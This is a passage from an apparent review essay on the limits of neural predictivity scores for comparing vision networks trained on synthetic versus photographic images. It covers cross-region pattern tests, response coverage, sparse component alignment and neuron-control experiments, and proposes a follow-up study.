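The researchers also reversed the test. A readout fitted on the abstract patterns predicted responses to other abstract patterns better than the original readout did, but almost none of that accuracy carried over to the rendered objects. The network's features could therefore predict V4 within each kind of image, but only with different weights. A high score on one kind of image shows only that some weighted sum of the features works for those images, so the network may still lack a feature that behaves like the neuron in general.

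The rendered objects also did little to show which network layer best matched each site. For many sites, the first layer predicted responses to these objects almost as well as the best layer did. For many sites, later layers were much better on the abstract patterns but no better on the rendered objects. Brain-Score's public V4 and IT benchmarks use the same kind of objects, so they may also fail to separate good layers from bad ones.

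Networks that better predicted responses to the rendered objects also tended to do better on the abstract patterns, so the ordinary score was still informative. Adversarially robust networks, which learn from images with tiny changes chosen to mislead them, often did much better on the abstract patterns than ordinary networks. However, neither the degree of robustness nor a network's accuracy on any of the common tests of object recognition with unusual images predicted how well it did on these patterns.

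*Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did find a link between how well models recognize images and how closely they match brain activity. The study compared 70 ImageNet-trained models with human fMRI data and measured each model's effective robustness, which is how much more accurate it is on unusual images than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. For example, if networks that score 76% on ordinary photographs usually score 40% on altered ones, a network that scores 76% and 46% has an effective robustness of 6 points. Models that were more robust to changes in texture were more similar to early visual areas, whether people had viewed natural or synthetic images. In V4 and IT, more robust models were more similar to the brain only when people had viewed synthetic images.

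The two studies' results do not necessarily conflict, because they used different species and measures of brain alignment, and Choksi and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how strong the link is. But the result in V4 and IT supports the objection, because the relationship appeared with synthetic images and not with natural ones. All 70 models trained on ImageNet, so the study does not directly test synthetic training.

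### Comparing patterns across brain regions

*Only Brains Align with Brains* found that, with linear readouts, the best of 47 models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. The researchers therefore consider this measure saturated in almost all brain regions.

Their alternative compares a model layer with all brain regions at once. One person's V1 is most similar to another person's V1, somewhat less similar to V2 and much less similar to regions that process faces. A good model of V1 should follow the same pattern. The researchers compute the correlation between the model's pattern and the brain's. In the example below, which uses invented scores, both models match V1 equally well.

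| Compared with | One person's V1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| V2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| V4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Face region | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Correlation with the brain's pattern | – | 0.99 | −0.42 |

Model B predicts V1 well, but it predicts every other region about as well, so its features are not specifically like those of V1. A single score for V1 would not show this.

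The patterns were very consistent from person to person, but no model matched people as closely as they matched each other. V-JEPA 2, a family of self-supervised video models, had the highest overall scores on the usual measures but failed the pattern test for most regions. Far fewer models did well on both. The researchers conclude that the usual measures may be enough to find models that are useful for predicting brain activity, but that claims that a model computes similarly to the brain need stronger evidence.

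### Which parts of the response does a network recover?

Even within one region, a single score averages over many voxels. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) asked which patterns of voxel activity a network predicts. For example, all the voxels in a region might become more active together, or some might become more active while others become less active. Each such pattern is a dimension of the region's response.

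1. Split the repeated recordings for each image into two halves.
2. Predict one half from the other to find the dimensions that the brain reproduces reliably. Give each a weight ω that is larger the more reliable it is.
3. Predict the responses from a network's features, and measure the share c of each dimension that the predictions recover, from 0 to 1.
4. Compute the weighted average, coverage = Σ ωc / Σ ω.

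Suppose three dimensions have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A network that recovers 100%, 90% and 80% of them, respectively, has a coverage of 0.7 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.96. A network that recovers 100%, 20% and 10% has a coverage of 0.75. If the last two dimensions contribute little to the voxels' average correlation, the two networks can have almost the same prediction score.

Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to the responses of NSD's eight participants to 515 natural scenes, in V1, V2, V3 and V4. They tested four network designs, each with random and with ImageNet-trained weights. In 29 cases, the trained and untrained versions of a design predicted a region almost equally well, with a mean difference in correlation of 0.0024. The trained version's coverage was still higher, by 0.149 on average. In 23 of the 29 cases, the difference in coverage exceeded the variation the researchers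 found between human brains with near-equal prediction scores.

This is direct evidence that a tie in predictivity can hide a real difference, even between a trained network and random weights. But such ties were probably uncommon. The study produced at most 448 pairs (four designs, eight people and 14 regions per person, seven in each hemisphere), and only 29 were ties. The results cover only early and intermediate areas, so they don't show whether similar ties occur in IT.

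### Separating visual pathways

Linear readouts and RSA also don't measure how responses are divided among single units. Suppose one system has a unit for faces and a unit for places, with responses of 1 and 0.2 to a portrait and 0.2 and 1 to a landscape. In a second system, one unit's response is the sum of these two values divided by √2, and the other's is the face value minus the place value, also divided by √2. The portrait then gives 0.85 and 0.57, and the landscape gives 0.85 and −0.57. The distance between the two images is 1.13 in both systems, and a linear map converts one system's responses into the other's exactly. But the two images most strongly excite different units in the first system and the same unit in the second.

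*Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) introduces a measure that detects this difference. The measure, sparse component alignment, breaks brain responses into 20 non-negative components, such as one that responds mainly to faces, and does the same with a network's features. For each pair of images, it records how often, over 50 runs, both images excite the same component most. A network scores well if it groups the images the way the brain does.

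The researchers used data from four NSD participants to compare the ventral, dorsal and lateral streams. The lateral stream handles motion and social information. Components in the ventral stream included faces, places, bodies, text and food, while those in the lateral stream included social interactions and hand actions. ImageNet-trained networks scored high for all three pathways on linear readouts and RSA. On sparse component alignment, they clearly matched the ventral stream but matched the other two much less well.

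The standard measures therefore obscured a difference between pathways with different functions. If a measure gives one network similar scores for regions that process faces and regions that process hand actions, then similar scores for two networks are weak evidence that the networks have the same features.

Neural predictivity also measures only how well a network predicts brain activity. In a study that York University (2026) announced in March, researchers did the reverse and tried to predict the network's units from recorded neurons. This was harder, according to Mineault, because networks have many features that the neural activity does not predict. Adversarially robust networks did better on the reversed test than ordinary ones. Networks trained on renders or fractals might have more or fewer of these features than networks trained on photographs, and ordinary predictivity would not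 reveal the difference.

### Steering neurons with images

A more demanding test uses the network to make images and checks whether they change a neuron's activity as predicted. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models that had seemed to predict neurons equally well differed on this test. Each model had to produce images that would set a neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far outside its usual range.

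In their 2025 abstract, Prince and colleagues, from the same group, described the method and gave detailed figures for two networks, a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust version of it.

1. They recorded from face patches, which are groups of face-selective neurons in the IT cortex of macaques, and fitted a linear readout for each site on 800 photographs. The two networks then predicted many sites almost equally well.
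2. They chose the five sites with the most reliable responses and ten starting photographs.
3. For each site and network, a program changed each photograph step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. This gave 11 versions of each photograph, evenly spaced in predicted response.
4. The next day, they showed these images to the monkey and correlated the measured responses with the predicted ones.

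| Animal | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The images from the robust network mostly changed the outlines of faces, while those from the standard network changed textures such as hair and fur. The standard network seems to have relied partly on textures that accompany faces in photographs. These textures are enough to predict responses to photographs but not to control the neurons.

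The researchers also made "controversial" images, for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explains the idea using handwritten digits. If people and all models recognise clear digits almost perfectly, the results cannot favour any model. It is more useful to test an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, because people's answers will agree with one model more than with the other.

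Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain mathematically how a good predictor can be bad at control. Suppose a neuron's response is y = x₁, where x₁ is a coarse feature that varies a lot across photographs (variance 1). A second feature, x₂, measures fine detail and varies little (variance 0.01). The fitted readout wrongly includes it:

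p = x₁ + 2x₂

If the two features are uncorrelated, the prediction still correlates with the response at 1/√1.04 = 0.98, because x₂ hardly changes from one photograph to the next. But to raise the predicted response efficiently, the program moves the image along the weights (1, 2), which changes x₂ twice as much as x₁. A step of length 1 raises the prediction by √5 ≈ 2.24 but the neuron's actual response by only 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, a fifth of the predicted increase.

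The theory fits the group's experiments, in which models that failed to control the neurons tended to add fine detail that had little effect on them. Some of these models could still predict which images from other models would work. Predicting responses to other models' images is therefore an easier test than making effective images.

This weakness could matter for synthetic training, because Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that fine detail is also a weak point of generated images. If a network trained on generated images learns unusual fine-detail features, ordinary neural predictivity may barely reflect them, while a control test should detect them. This is still only a prediction from the theory.

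### Trained and untrained networks still differ clearly

The main reply to the objection is that neural predictivity scores do differ between networks. In IT, for example, Xie and colleagues' photograph-trained network scored more than twice as high as their untrained one. Ren and Bashivan found that training improved prediction in V4 for both rendered objects and abstract patterns.

The reply succeeds against the strongest version of the objection. The network trained on renders also scored about twice as high as the untrained one in IT, so it learned much that random weights do not provide. The tests would therefore detect a network with useless features, at least in IT.

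But detecting a large difference doesn't show that a test can detect a smaller one. The robust and standard ResNet-50s were both trained and made similar predictions, and their correlations in the control test differed by about 0.4. The reply is also weaker in early visual areas. Training on photographs barely raised Xie and colleagues' score in V1, and Nakamura and colleagues found some ties between trained and untrained networks in V1 to V4. Near-ties between synthetic-trained and photograph-trained networks are therefore least informative in these areas, where they are also most common.

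The objection does not favour either kind of training, because more sensitive tests could show that photograph-trained networks are much closer to the brain, or that some synthetic-trained networks are closer than their scores suggest. Robust training improved control without a new collection of photographs, so changes to the training images that look minor to a person can matter a lot.

### An experiment on synthetic-trained networks

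The published results from these more sensitive tests mostly concern networks trained on photographs. Gifford et al., Choksi et al., Nakamura et al. and Marvi et al. all used such networks, and some compared them with untrained ones. None of the 47 models in *Only Brains Align with Brains* was trained only on synthetic images, and Prince et al. reported on a standard ResNet-50 and its robust version. The most useful next step would be to apply the same tests to networks that differ only in their training images.

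Researchers could check some of this without new recordings, because NSD and NSD-synthetic are public. They could train the same network design on photographs, rendered images, generated images and procedural images, using the same contrastive method and number of images each time. They would train several copies of each network from different random weights and include an untrained version. They would fit the readouts on NSD's natural scenes, then test them separately on ordinary scenes, unusual scenes and each class of artificial image. Separate results would show whether a network trained on noise did well only on noise. Researchers could also compute recovery profiles and cross-region patterns from the same data.

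Another easy check is to fit one readout to the features of the photograph-trained and synthetic-trained networks together. If this combined readout predicts held-out responses better than either network alone, the two networks account for partly different aspects of the responses, even if their scores are tied. Combining two copies of the network that were both trained on photographs would show how much of the gain comes from having more features.

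IT would need a new control experiment:

1. Record responses in V4 and IT to a varied set of photographs, and fit a readout for every network and site.
2. Select sites where the photograph-trained network and a synthetic-trained one predict held-out photographs about equally well.
3. Use each network to make series of images from the same starting pictures, including photographs and rendered objects, so that neither network always starts from familiar images.
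4. Add controversial images for which the two networks predict opposite responses.
5. Show all the images to the animal, and compare the measured responses with each network's predictions for its own images and for the other network's.
6. Repeat the experiment in a second animal.

The experiment should also include a standard and a robust network, both trained on photographs, because the difference between them is already known. If the experiment did not reproduce that difference, finding none between networks trained on photographs and networks trained on renders would mean little.

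The number of sites matters too. Prince and colleagues used five per monkey, which was enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 between two networks. The standard network's control scores had a standard deviation across sites of 0.12 in one monkey and 0.19 in the other. With that much variation, a standard calculation for comparing two independent groups suggests that it would take roughly 20 to 60 sites to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. Testing both networks on the same sites could reduce that number.

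If synthetic-trained and photograph-trained networks controlled neurons equally well, while the standard and robust networks still differed, the near-tie in neural predictivity would be much stronger evidence that photographs are unnecessary. If the photograph-trained network controlled neurons better, by more than copies of the same network differ from one another, the original test would have missed an effect of the training images.
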